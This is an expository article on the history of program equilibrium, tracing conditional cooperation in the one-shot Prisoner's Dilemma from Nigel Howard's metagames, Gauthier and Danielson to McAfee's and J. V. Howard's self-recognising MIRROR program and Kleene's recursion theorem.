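# Program equilibrium in economics and computer science: from McAfee and J. V. Howard to Tennenholtz, Kalai and Fortnow

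## Programs as players: the ideas and the question

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program receives the text of the others, and its output counts as its owner's move in an ordinary game. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004.

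Two self-interested players can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although standard theory predicts that they will not. This result drew people to the subject, and two people reached it before Tennenholtz. The economist Preston McAfee had it in 1984, and J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics published it in 1988. Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, later rediscovered it independently. More recently, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest applying the model to AI agents, mutually transparent institutions and commitments.

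### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied its name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, they get token sentences. Keeping silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

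J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) uses the payoffs below, with Row's payoff first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. J. V. Howard thought this was the most powerful argument for defecting, partly because it works against any opponent, even an irrational one.

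A second argument uses equilibrium. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered combinations of strategies, now called Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy earns the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because at least one player would gain by switching strategies in any other outcome.

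Nash allowed players to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's moves, and the payoff is then an average. Nash proved that with mixed strategies every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let Row cooperate with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Row's average payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*. Row's own cooperation lowers this payoff by one unit and Column's raises it by two, so randomising never makes cooperation worthwhile for Row.

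When players use mixed strategies, they randomize independently, as if each tossed a private coin. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of moves, as when both players act on one public coin toss. The difference can affect their payoffs. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 3, players who used a shared coin to decide which of them defected alone would each get 2.5 on average, while the best equal payoff they could reach with private coins is 2.125. With J. V. Howard's numbers, players can reach every pair of average payoffs with private coins that they can reach with a shared coin, so the distinction can matter only in other games.

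### Threats and repeated play

How badly can Column hurt Row? Whatever Column does, Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 1 + 2*q*. Column makes this as small as possible by never cooperating, and Row is left with 1. That figure is Row's threat point, the payoff to which the other players can hold a player down whatever that player does. For player *i* with payoff function *u*, the general formula is

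*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s own strategies of *u*ᵢ).

The order of the two operations matters because player *i* chooses a best reply to the punishment. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least the player's threat point, *v*ᵢ. No equilibrium can give a player less, since the player could always switch to a best reply and get at least *v*ᵢ. With three or more players, the punishers could sometimes force a player's payoff lower by secretly correlating their moves. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note this possibility but rule it out, as does the rest of the literature on repeated games.

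Threats become effective when the same players meet repeatedly. The classical folk theorem for infinitely repeated games applies to any payoffs that the players can produce together, using a correlated strategy if necessary, and that give every player more than the threat point. If the players care enough about the future, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs on average. The result is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

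Fudenberg and Maskin give the proof in a few lines. Everyone plays the moves that produce the desired payoffs until someone deviates, after which the others hold the deviator to the threat point forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting. Let a payoff in the next round count for δ times the same payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1. Permanent cooperation gives each player 2 a round. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which averages 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. A player therefore gains nothing by defecting if δ is at least one half.

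The theorem has two well-known weaknesses. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Punishment can also hurt the punishers, so they may not want to carry it out when the time comes, and much of Fudenberg and Maskin's paper is about how to give them a reason to do so.

Tennenholtz (2004) pointed out in *Program Equilibrium* that programs bring the logic of the folk theorem into a game played once. A player deviates by submitting a different program, and the other programs can detect this and respond to it before anyone has moved. A submitted program also carries out its punishment even if its owner no longer wants it to.

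### Programs that read programs

All of this depends on one program being able to take another as input. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's early description of the stored-program computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions for the machine to carry out and a file that the machine can read, copy or compare with other files. Logicians had a similar device called Gödel numbering, a fixed rule that turns any string of symbols into a whole number from which the string can be recovered. Any program that accepts a number as input can therefore accept a program. J. V. Howard credited the economist K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

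In a two-player program game, Row submits a program *P* and Column submits a program *Q*. Row's move is the output of *P* when it reads *Q*, and Column's move is the output of *Q* when it reads *P*. The payoffs for these moves are given in the table above, as before.

The dominance argument does not carry over to the choice of programs. It compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed, but Row now chooses a program, and Column's move may depend on that program. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Row then earns 1 by submitting a program that always defects and 2 by submitting a copy of Column's program. So "always defect" does not dominate every other program, even though defection still dominates cooperation as a move.

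A more obvious plan for Row is to write a program that predicts its opponent. *P* could run *Q* on the text of *P* and choose a reply to what *Q* does. This works if *Q* is simple. If *Q* follows the same plan, *P* simulates *Q*, which simulates *P*, which simulates *Q* again, and so on, so no copy ever chooses a move. J. V. Howard described this infinite regress and concluded that the rules must limit running time or the number of program steps. Tennenholtz avoided it by allowing only programs without loops, which always stop. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed arbitrary programs but reduced a player's payoff with every step of computation and gave a payoff of zero to a player whose program never halted.

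Even a cleverer predictor cannot, in general, avoid the regress by analysing the opponent's text without running it. Fenner's lecture notes, *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024), give the standard argument. Suppose that a program *D* always stops and is meant to predict whether any given program will accept a given input. Someone can write a program that runs *D* on its own text and then does the opposite of what *D* predicted, so *D* is wrong about that program. A player in a program game may still predict many opponents correctly, and much of the later work consists of finding useful classes of programs for which prediction succeeds.

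### What the recursion theorem allows

Fenner's argument needs a program that can examine its own text. A program that cooperates only with its copies must be able to do this too. It is not obvious that such a program can exist unless someone gives it the text, because a program that contained a complete quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself.

A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene solves this problem. Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note from 1938. When students once asked Kleene how he had discovered the proof, he answered, perhaps facetiously, that he had "fiddled around" with one of its assumptions.

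In Fenner's version, *A* is any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data *w*. By the theorem, there is a program *R* that takes only *w* and behaves exactly as *A* would if given *w* and the text of *R*. In effect, a programmer can write "my own text" anywhere in a program, because an ordinary program with that behaviour exists.

The proof builds *R* explicitly. First write a program *F* that takes the text of any program *M* and prints a new program with two instructions:

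1. Run *M* on the text of *M*, and call the result *r*.
2. Run *A* on *r* and *w*.

*F* only prints these instructions and does not carry them out, so it always stops. Let *R* be the program that *F* prints when given its own text as input. Since *F* takes the place of *M*, the first instruction of *R* is to run *F* on the text of *F*. The output of that run is *R*, by definition. So *r* is the text of *R*, and the second instruction runs *A* on the text of *R* and *w*, as the theorem requires. *R* produces its own text by following instructions in the first part of its run, without ever containing a full quotation of itself.

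If *A* compares its two inputs and accepts exactly when they are identical, the resulting program *R* accepts its own text and rejects every other. This is the self-recognising program of McAfee and J. V. Howard if *w* is the opponent's program, "accept" means "cooperate" and "reject" means "defect". Fenner also proves a version, based on a theorem of Raymond Smullyan, for two different programs that each have access to both texts.

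The theorem does not guarantee that a self-referring program will stop. One of Fenner's exercises describes a program that only runs itself on its own input. Such a program exists, but it runs for ever. Access to a program's text also does not reveal what the program will do. The self-recognising program avoids both problems because it compares its own text with its opponent's, without trying to predict the opponent's behaviour. However, it therefore treats a copy of itself with one extra space as a different program.

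### Who learned it from whom

The same short program appears in economics, in computer science and on the internet forum LessWrong. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a LessWrong post, contains the program, the argument that it is a best reply to itself, and a reference to Kleene's theorem. The post then introduces a program that uses proofs to recognise opponents whose texts differ from its own. Did these ideas pass from one group to the next, or did several people work them out separately? The idea is simple enough that anyone who knows both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the recursion theorem could find it unaided, so a resemblance between two papers is weak evidence that one drew on the other.

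Citations are better evidence, though they vary in strength. A citation shows that an author knew of a work by the time that version went to print, but not that the author had read it or took the idea from it. Tennenholtz mentions the treatment of conditional moves by "Howard and Danielson" but cites only the Stanford Encyclopedia for it. "Howard" could be J. V. Howard or Nigel Howard, who had published a theory of conditional strategies, called metagames, in 1971.

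A missing citation is weak evidence that an author did not know of a work. In an undated version of their paper *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credited Tennenholtz with introducing the concept. The journal version, accepted in November 2011, has nearly the same opening sentence but credits J. V. Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. A reader with only the undated version could wrongly conclude that van der Hoek and colleagues never learned of J. V. Howard's paper. A missing citation is stronger evidence when the work would have answered a question that the author raises. Fortnow cites neither McAfee nor J. V. Howard, and asks whether Kleene's theorem could remove the need to give each program its own code. J. V. Howard had printed a program in 1988 that recognised itself without any such input, so Fortnow had probably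 not seen it.

Dates alone cannot establish that one paper influenced another. Nobody writing in 1988 could have borrowed from a 2004 paper, but the sixteen-year gap does not show that the 2004 paper drew on the earlier work. Unpublished manuscripts make influence harder to judge from dates, because they can circulate for years without being mentioned in print.

The best evidence is an author's own account of what they knew and when, especially if it credits someone else. Just before the 1988 paper was printed, J. V. Howard added a note reporting the discovery that McAfee had independently established the result in an unpublished 1984 article.

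## Conditional strategies before programs: Nigel Howard, Gauthier and Danielson

Before McAfee and J. V. Howard wrote about programs, others had tried to support cooperation with the conditional offer "I will cooperate if you will." The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such strategy, because each player must choose without seeing the other's choice. Adding it to the game is difficult because both players may want their move to depend on the other's.

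Suppose Row and Column each have the strategy of doing whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit these strategies, and nothing in the strategies determines which one occurs. Now suppose Row still imitates Column, but Column does the opposite of Row. No pair of moves fits both strategies, because Row's requires the moves to match and Column's requires them to differ. The 2003 version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these two cases to explain why it is hard to say which conditional strategies players can have.

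### Nigel Howard's metagames

According to the encyclopedia, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such strategies systematically. (The "Howard" whom Tennenholtz mentioned when citing this entry is therefore almost certainly Nigel Howard.) His 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality* avoided the circle by arranging strategies in levels and letting players react only to strategies from the level below. The base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any game can be extended to a larger one, a metagame, in which one player keeps the same strategies and the other chooses a reaction, a rule that assigns a move to each of those strategies.

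Let Column be the first to react. Row still chooses between cooperating and defecting, and Column now has four possible reactions: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite of Row. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
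| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

There is no longer any circularity, because Row's move does not depend on anything. But the players still cannot cooperate in equilibrium. If Column imitates Row, Row's best reply is to cooperate and both get 2, but Column could then get 3 by switching to "always defect". The only equilibrium is for Row to defect and Column to always defect.

The same table describes a game in which Row moves first and Column sees the move before replying. David Hume described such a case two centuries before game theory. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, but neither helps the other, because the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it. The result is the same if a referee picks the first mover at random. According to the encyclopedia, the only equilibrium is then for each player to defect if they go first,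 and to defect whatever the other player did if they go second.

Cooperation becomes possible one level up, where Row can react to Column's reactions. Column has four of these and Row assigns a move to each, so Row has 2⁴ = 16 rules to choose from. Suppose Row cooperates if Column's reaction is to imitate, and defects against the other three. Column then faces these choices:

| Column's reaction | Row's move | Column's move | Column's payoff |
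|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

Column does best by imitating. When Column imitates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row has no reason to change either. This is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The moves are also well defined, because Column's reaction determines Row's move, which then determines Column's move.

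In a second cooperative equilibrium, Row also cooperates with a Column who always cooperates. Column gets 2 from either always cooperating or imitating, and so gains nothing by switching. If Row also cooperated with "always defect" or "do the opposite", Column could get 3 by switching to that policy. Universal defection is a third equilibrium, so metagames make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. If the players do not randomise, these three are the only equilibria among the 64 combinations.

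Nigel Howard found a cooperative equilibrium in both games at this level, whichever player reacts first, and in every higher-level game. The rules soon become too numerous to manage. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, counted 65,536 at the next level.

Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, called the metagame solution descriptive rather than normative, so it was not meant to advise players on what to choose. J. V. Howard recounts that Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two rational players in the same position must make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, and that each should therefore cooperate. Rapoport did not press this argument and later supported the metagame analysis instead. J. V. Howard's 1988 paper, which presents the self-recognising program, cites Nigel Howard's book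 for that analysis, so he knew about metagames by the time the paper went to print.

As advice, metagames have two serious problems, both of which the encyclopedia raises. First, the players must agree on a level and on who imitates and who judges the imitator, but the base game doesn't specify how. Second, nothing enforces a player's announcement. In the cooperative equilibrium, Row cooperates because Column has announced an intention to imitate. Column can then get 3 instead of 2 by ignoring the announcement, so Row has little reason to believe it. Kalai and coauthors, who later proposed commitment devices, also criticised metagames.

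### Gauthier's transparent players

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier came to the problem of enforcement from moral philosophy. Thomas Hobbes had imagined a "Foole" who accepts that making agreements is rational but doubts that keeping them is. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) replied by comparing straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever brings them the highest payoff, with constrained maximisers, who are disposed to give up that pursuit for a fair outcome that is good for everyone. He argued that constrained maximisers can expect to do better.

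MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because the disposition brings the highest payoff anyone can get in practice when dealing with them. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The second step is meant to answer the worry about Column's broken announcement, since a constrained maximiser does not reconsider when the time comes to cooperate.

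The argument works only if other people can tell who has which disposition. Gauthier called people "transparent" if others can see their intentions. Among fully transparent people, a constrained maximiser gets 2 with another constrained maximiser and 1 with a straightforward maximiser. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 with everybody, because constrained maximisers foresee the defection and defect as well.

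Real people are at best translucent, and others sometimes misjudge them. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, the straightforward maximiser exploits the other's mistaken trust with probability *q*. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

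- 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* for a constrained maximiser,
- 1 + 2*rq* for a straightforward maximiser.

The constrained disposition does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. If only a tenth is, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, so the first few cooperators in a mostly unconstrained population need to be very good at telling who else is constrained.

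Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but still objected that the argument arguably covers only one rational person joining a population that follows simple rules and makes no strategic choices. The inequality above has this limitation, since it takes *r* as fixed. If everyone chooses a disposition, *r* depends on those choices, and each person's best choice depends on *r*.

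Transparency also brings back the circularity that Nigel Howard had avoided. A constrained maximiser cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, so when two of them meet, each one's choice depends on what it expects from the other. Much as with the two imitators, their rule allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The payoff of 2 in the calculation assumes that they both cooperate.

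### Danielson's programs

Peter Danielson, another Canadian philosopher, built such players to find out what they would do. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he put what the publisher calls "moral robots" into a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they did better than amoral competitors. The robots were programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Philipps explains that Danielson wanted to test morality in single encounters, with no future gains to hope for, and that the programs could recognise each other's strategies.

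In Danielson's approach, as the encyclopedia describes it, an agent is a computer program, which may contain lines that let other programs read and execute it. A conditional strategy is then an algorithm that defines what kind of player the agent is and runs as written, rather than an intention that a player might abandon. Danielson did not restrict programs to Nigel Howard's hierarchy, so an agent's designer need not choose a level.

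Without the hierarchy, however, the circle returns as an endless regress in which each program tries to predict the other. If two programs each predict the other's move and then do the opposite, two outcomes would fit their strategies, each with one program cooperating and the other defecting, but the programs will probably never reach either. Such a pair of programs is called "incoherent". A program that imitates its opponent in the obvious way has the same trouble against one that does the opposite of what it predicts.

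A successful program therefore has to be able to move against many different opponents, including its own copies, and earn good payoffs. The simplest programs don't do both. "Always defect" never loops but gets only 1 from its copies, while "always cooperate" gets 0 from any program that recognises and exploits it.

Danielson had more success with two others. One is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which cooperates if the opponent would cooperate in return. The other, Danielson's own proposal, is the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate in return for cooperation and would also defect in return for defection. Neither definition says clearly what happens when such a program meets its own copy, but Danielson managed to write approximations of both that cooperate with themselves. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the encyclopedia's account of their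 results comes to this:

| Opponent | Constrained maximiser gets | Reciprocal cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2 | 2 |

The programs differ only in how they treat an opponent who cooperates unconditionally. They correspond to Row's rules in the two cooperative equilibria of the metagame. Nigel Howard's equilibria give no reason to prefer one over the other, because Column imitates in both and Row never meets an unconditional cooperator, but the difference matters in a mixed population.

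Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster" for exploiting the innocent. According to Philipps, Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument. Constrained maximisers help unconditional cooperators survive, and so indirectly support the straightforward maximisers they are trying to resist, who live off unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both unconditional cooperators and straightforward maximisers. Gauthier had compared this to a farmer killing all the rabbits to starve the foxes. Philipps found the reasoning repellent when applied to real people. He also doubted that it was rational, because a player known to exploit trust gives others a reason to withhold it.

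This distrust appears when two reciprocal cooperators meet. A reciprocal cooperator can easily decide how to play against an imitator. It sees that the imitator returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, so it cooperates, and the imitator does the same. But another reciprocal cooperator reacts to its opponent's rule rather than to its opponent's move. To classify the second program, the first must know how the second would classify the first, and so on. Philipps argued that neither can safely cooperate first, because the other might take advantage. A rule of this kind usually gives a definite answer when one player reasons a level above the other, and the number of undecidable pairs grows as both players move up together.

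Philipps proposed that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule does not settle what they should do. Danielson had already suggested a more restricted version. Philipps's default resembles the self-recognising program in that players cooperate because they are alike. But it applies only after their rule has failed to produce a decision, and it requires the same rule rather than identical program text, so an extra space in one program need not prevent cooperation.

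Danielson also judged success differently from Nigel Howard, whose metagame strategies can each be compared with every alternative at the same level. According to the encyclopedia, such a comparison makes no sense when any two programs may meet, so Danielson's programs count as successful because they do well against familiar opponents. Program equilibrium is a harder test because it also covers unfamiliar programs.

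*Artificial Morality* came out four years after J. V. Howard's paper. According to the publisher's description, Danielson sides with Gauthier and McClennen. Philipps's reference list contains neither J. V. Howard nor McAfee, but only the text and bibliography of *Artificial Morality* can show whether Danielson cited either of them. The encyclopedia's section on transparent players does not mention them, so anyone who followed Tennenholtz's citation to that section would have learned about programs that read and execute one another, but not that J. V. Howard had already published one that cooperates with its copies.

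## The self-recognising program: McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988

Preston McAfee described the self-recognising program in 1984, in an article he never published. In 1988, J. V. Howard published a paper in *Theory and Decision* with a full listing of the program in BASIC. Howard used programs to see whether an old argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma could be made precise.

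### The argument from similarity

Rapoport suggested that two rational players in the same position must choose alike. If so, they can get only 2 each or 1 each, and both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American* in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes his reasoning: if he was no different from anyone else as a rational thinker, and reasoning led him to cooperate, it would lead everyone to cooperate. He said this required no mystical causality, only "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal". Most players in a tournament Hofstadter ran defected. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that decision theorists dispute his view that knowing the other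 player has a similar mind is enough.

The argument is strange because Row's choice does not cause Column's, yet Row is supposed to choose as if it settled what Column does. J. V. Howard collected similar cases. In one, from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, a Calvinist abstains from sin in order to have been saved, although God decided the matter long ago. In another, a citizen votes in a large election that one vote will almost certainly not decide, reasoning that many people with similar inclinations will then vote too.

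The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take a second box as well, which always holds a small sum. A reliable predictor puts a million pounds in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The contents are fixed by the time the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields a little more than taking the closed box alone, but players who take only the closed box usually find the million.

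J. V. Howard proposed a model of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which computer programs take the place of people. He did not want to enter "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". The model does not assume that the players are rational, or even that a rational choice always exists. He had used the same approach for a problem about statistical inference in his 1975 paper "Computable Explanations", and thought it often made philosophical problems clearer.

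Using programs also avoids a logical difficulty that the economist Karl Wärneryd later described in *Observable Strategies* (2009). Gauthier's transparent people had two dispositions, constrained and straightforward. But someone could also be disposed to cooperate with both kinds of people, or only with straightforward maximisers. Once these dispositions are allowed, the first two must specify how to treat people who have them. This creates still more possible dispositions, so the list is never complete.

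Wärneryd proved that no set can contain every strategy that depends on the opponent's strategy. Suppose that a set *S* did, with each strategy assigning a move to every strategy in *S*. A new strategy could then meet each *s* in *S* with the opposite of the move that *s* makes against itself. The new strategy differs from every *s* in its move against *s*, so *S* did not contain it. Program games avoid this contradiction because they allow only strategies that can be written as programs, and no program follows the new rule against all the others.

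### Binmore's suggestion

J. V. Howard took from Ken Binmore the idea of players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads, so that each can read the other's program but not their own. Both men were at the London School of Economics. J. V. Howard's reference list contains nothing by Binmore, so he may have heard the idea in conversation or seen it in a draft.

Binmore published a version of the idea in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). If the players are modelled as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, a game can begin with an exchange of Gödel numbers. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote the passage in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). In it, Binmore also criticises players who assume that everyone reasons as they do. He compares them to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that his play was correct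 and would have won if the others had played correctly too. Binmore thought rational players should be able to exploit bad play.

This criticism applies directly to Rapoport's argument. Binmore did not accept Rapoport's conclusion either; LaVictoire and colleagues note that he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. J. V. Howard therefore took the setting, but not the result, from Binmore.

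### The rules of the imaginary tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already made programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In his first tournament each pair played 200 rounds, and in his second the number of rounds was random, with a median of 200. Programs could recognise individual opponents and keep a record of their moves. Rapoport's entry, TIT-FOR-TAT, cooperated in the first round and then copied the opponent's previous move. It did extremely well, although it can never outscore its opponent. It was also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of different programs entering a population of TIT-FOR-TAT players would do worse than the rest and die out.

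J. V. Howard wanted a comparable solution for a game played once. In his imaginary tournament, people submit programs, the organiser enters several copies of each, and every player meets every other player exactly once. The players wear masks, so they cannot recognise individuals, but each receives its opponent's program and can therefore recognise the opponent's type. Two players are of the same type if they have the same program. Stored data count as part of the program, so remembering an earlier game changes a player's type.

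One of Axelrod's entrants, J. Graaskamp, had written a program that tried to recognise a copy of itself from the other player's first 56 moves. A single game has no earlier moves, so the program has to examine the opponent's text instead.

### An algorithm that recognises itself

J. V. Howard first gave the algorithm in English. It consists of a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If the passage is *T*, the whole algorithm is

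*T* "*T*"

The instructions in *T* amount to this:

1. Check that the candidate begins with the passage in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of the candidate is that passage again, in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, declare the candidate to be the same algorithm. Otherwise declare it different.

The passage ends with a statement that the quoted text follows. The first check requires the candidate to begin with *T*, and the second requires it to continue with "*T*". Only the algorithm itself, *T* "*T*", passes both.

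The algorithm quotes only its first half and uses the quotation twice, once to check the candidate's instructions and once to check the candidate's quotation. The proof of Kleene's recursion theorem relies on the same trick.

The BASIC program has 37 lines, numbered in tens. Lines 10 to 180 are instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat these 18 instructions in order as DATA lines, which BASIC stores as text for the program to read and does not execute. For example, the DATA line for `10 linenum = 0` is `190 DATA linenum = 0`. Line 370 marks the end.

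The program reads the opponent's listing one line at a time and compares each line with the line it expects. It makes two passes through its own DATA lines to work out what to expect:

| Opponent's lines | How the program builds the expected line |
|---|---|
| 10 to 180 | Line number, then the text of the next DATA line |
| 190 to 360 | Line number, then the word DATA, then the text of the next DATA line |
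| 370 | Line number, then the word END |

The RESTORE command sends the program back to its first DATA line before the second pass, while the line numbers continue from 190. Each pass ends when the program reads a DATA line that contains only the word STOP. At the first mismatch, the program prints "Different Program" and stops. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program".

Replacing the two messages with "defect" and "cooperate" is enough to turn this into a player. J. V. Howard called the resulting strategy MIRROR. Since it never runs the opponent's program, it needs at most 37 comparisons to decide.

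### What MIRROR earns

J. V. Howard worked out the scores in a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect. A defector gets 1 point against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 points against each of the other four MIRROR programs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

The same calculation works for any numbers. With *m* MIRROR programs and *d* defectors, the scores are

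- MIRROR: 2(*m* − 1) + *d*
- Always defect: *m* + *d* − 1

Each MIRROR program therefore scores *m* − 1 points more than each defector, so one MIRROR program ties with the defectors and two beat them. The number of defectors does not matter, because a MIRROR program and a defector both get 1 from any other defector. Gauthier's constrained maximisers could be exploited when they mistook a defector for one of their own, so they had to recognise each other often enough to make up for those losses. MIRROR never makes this mistake, because it compares whole texts.

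Adding programs that always cooperate does not change the lead either, because MIRROR defects against them and gets 3 from each, as a defector does. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also defects against such programs.

J. V. Howard thought the tournament made Rapoport's argument "completely clear". If everyone uses MIRROR, every game ends in cooperation, and a small group of different programs entering the population will do badly and disappear after a few generations. He therefore considered the Prisoner's Dilemma solved in this model, in the same sense that TIT-FOR-TAT solves the repeated game. Tennenholtz later presented two MIRROR programs as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which people choose programs, but Howard did not describe them that way.

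The model does support one part of Rapoport's argument, that two copies of a program given the same text must make the same move. But two programs that always defect also make the same move, and they get 1 each, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. Cooperation is in a player's interest because MIRROR defects against every other program, so anyone who replaces MIRROR with something else gets at most 1 from players who still use it. This is closer to the threats of the folk theorem than to Hofstadter's faith in universal reason.

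It is also a partial answer to Binmore. MIRROR checks whether its opponent's text matches its own, rather than assuming that the opponent reasons as it does, and it has a reply to every program. But its play against most programs is crude. If an opponent correctly predicts MIRROR's move and copies it, MIRROR still defects because the opponent's text differs from its own. Both then get 1, although MIRROR could have got 2 by cooperating.

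### Twins, partners and shared subroutines

One objection is that two players with the same program are really one player, so they are not playing a proper Prisoner's Dilemma. J. V. Howard replied that the programs need not be identical throughout. A more sophisticated program could find the subroutine, or self-contained part, that its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and compare it with its own. Programs with different memories and behaviour in other games could then cooperate, as long as their subroutines matched and did not consult those memories. Howard compared the subroutine to a gene shared by otherwise different individuals.

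The comparison with genes raised another question, since biologists already had an explanation for cooperation between relatives. If two individuals share a gene, the gene benefits from the payoffs of both. Adding the two payoffs in each cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the game from the gene's point of view:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
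| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Here cooperation is better whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. But MIRROR players keep their separate payoffs, and each would still prefer to defect against a cooperator.

J. V. Howard pointed out that the algorithm could be modified to give two programs, *P* and *Q*, that recognise each other but not themselves, which showed that relatedness was unnecessary. Each cooperates with the other and defects against copies of itself. He called this a model of symbiosis. In a tournament with defectors, each copy of *P* or *Q* outscores a defector by one point for every copy of the other program, so each type does better when the other is common.

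Biologists had also imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and makes them help others with the label. A mutant could keep the beard and receive help without giving any. MIRROR is safe from such mutants because its label is the whole program, including the part that cooperates. Comparing subroutines is less safe, because a program could contain the right subroutine as a decoy and use another one to play. The opponent must therefore establish which subroutine will run. No method can do that for every possible program, but tournament rules could require a standard layout.

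### Faster programs and Newcomb's problem

J. V. Howard next supposed that every program gets the same time to decide, but some run on faster computers. A "superior" program may then have time to work out what an "inferior" one will do against it. The superior program could adopt a strategy he called TAT-FOR-TAT, in which it predicts the inferior program's move and makes the same move. He identified this as a first-level strategy in Nigel Howard's metagames.

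The inferior program is now in the position of the player in Newcomb's problem. The superior program predicts its move and matches it, so the inferior program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The dominance argument for defecting fails here because the superior program never makes the same move in both cases.

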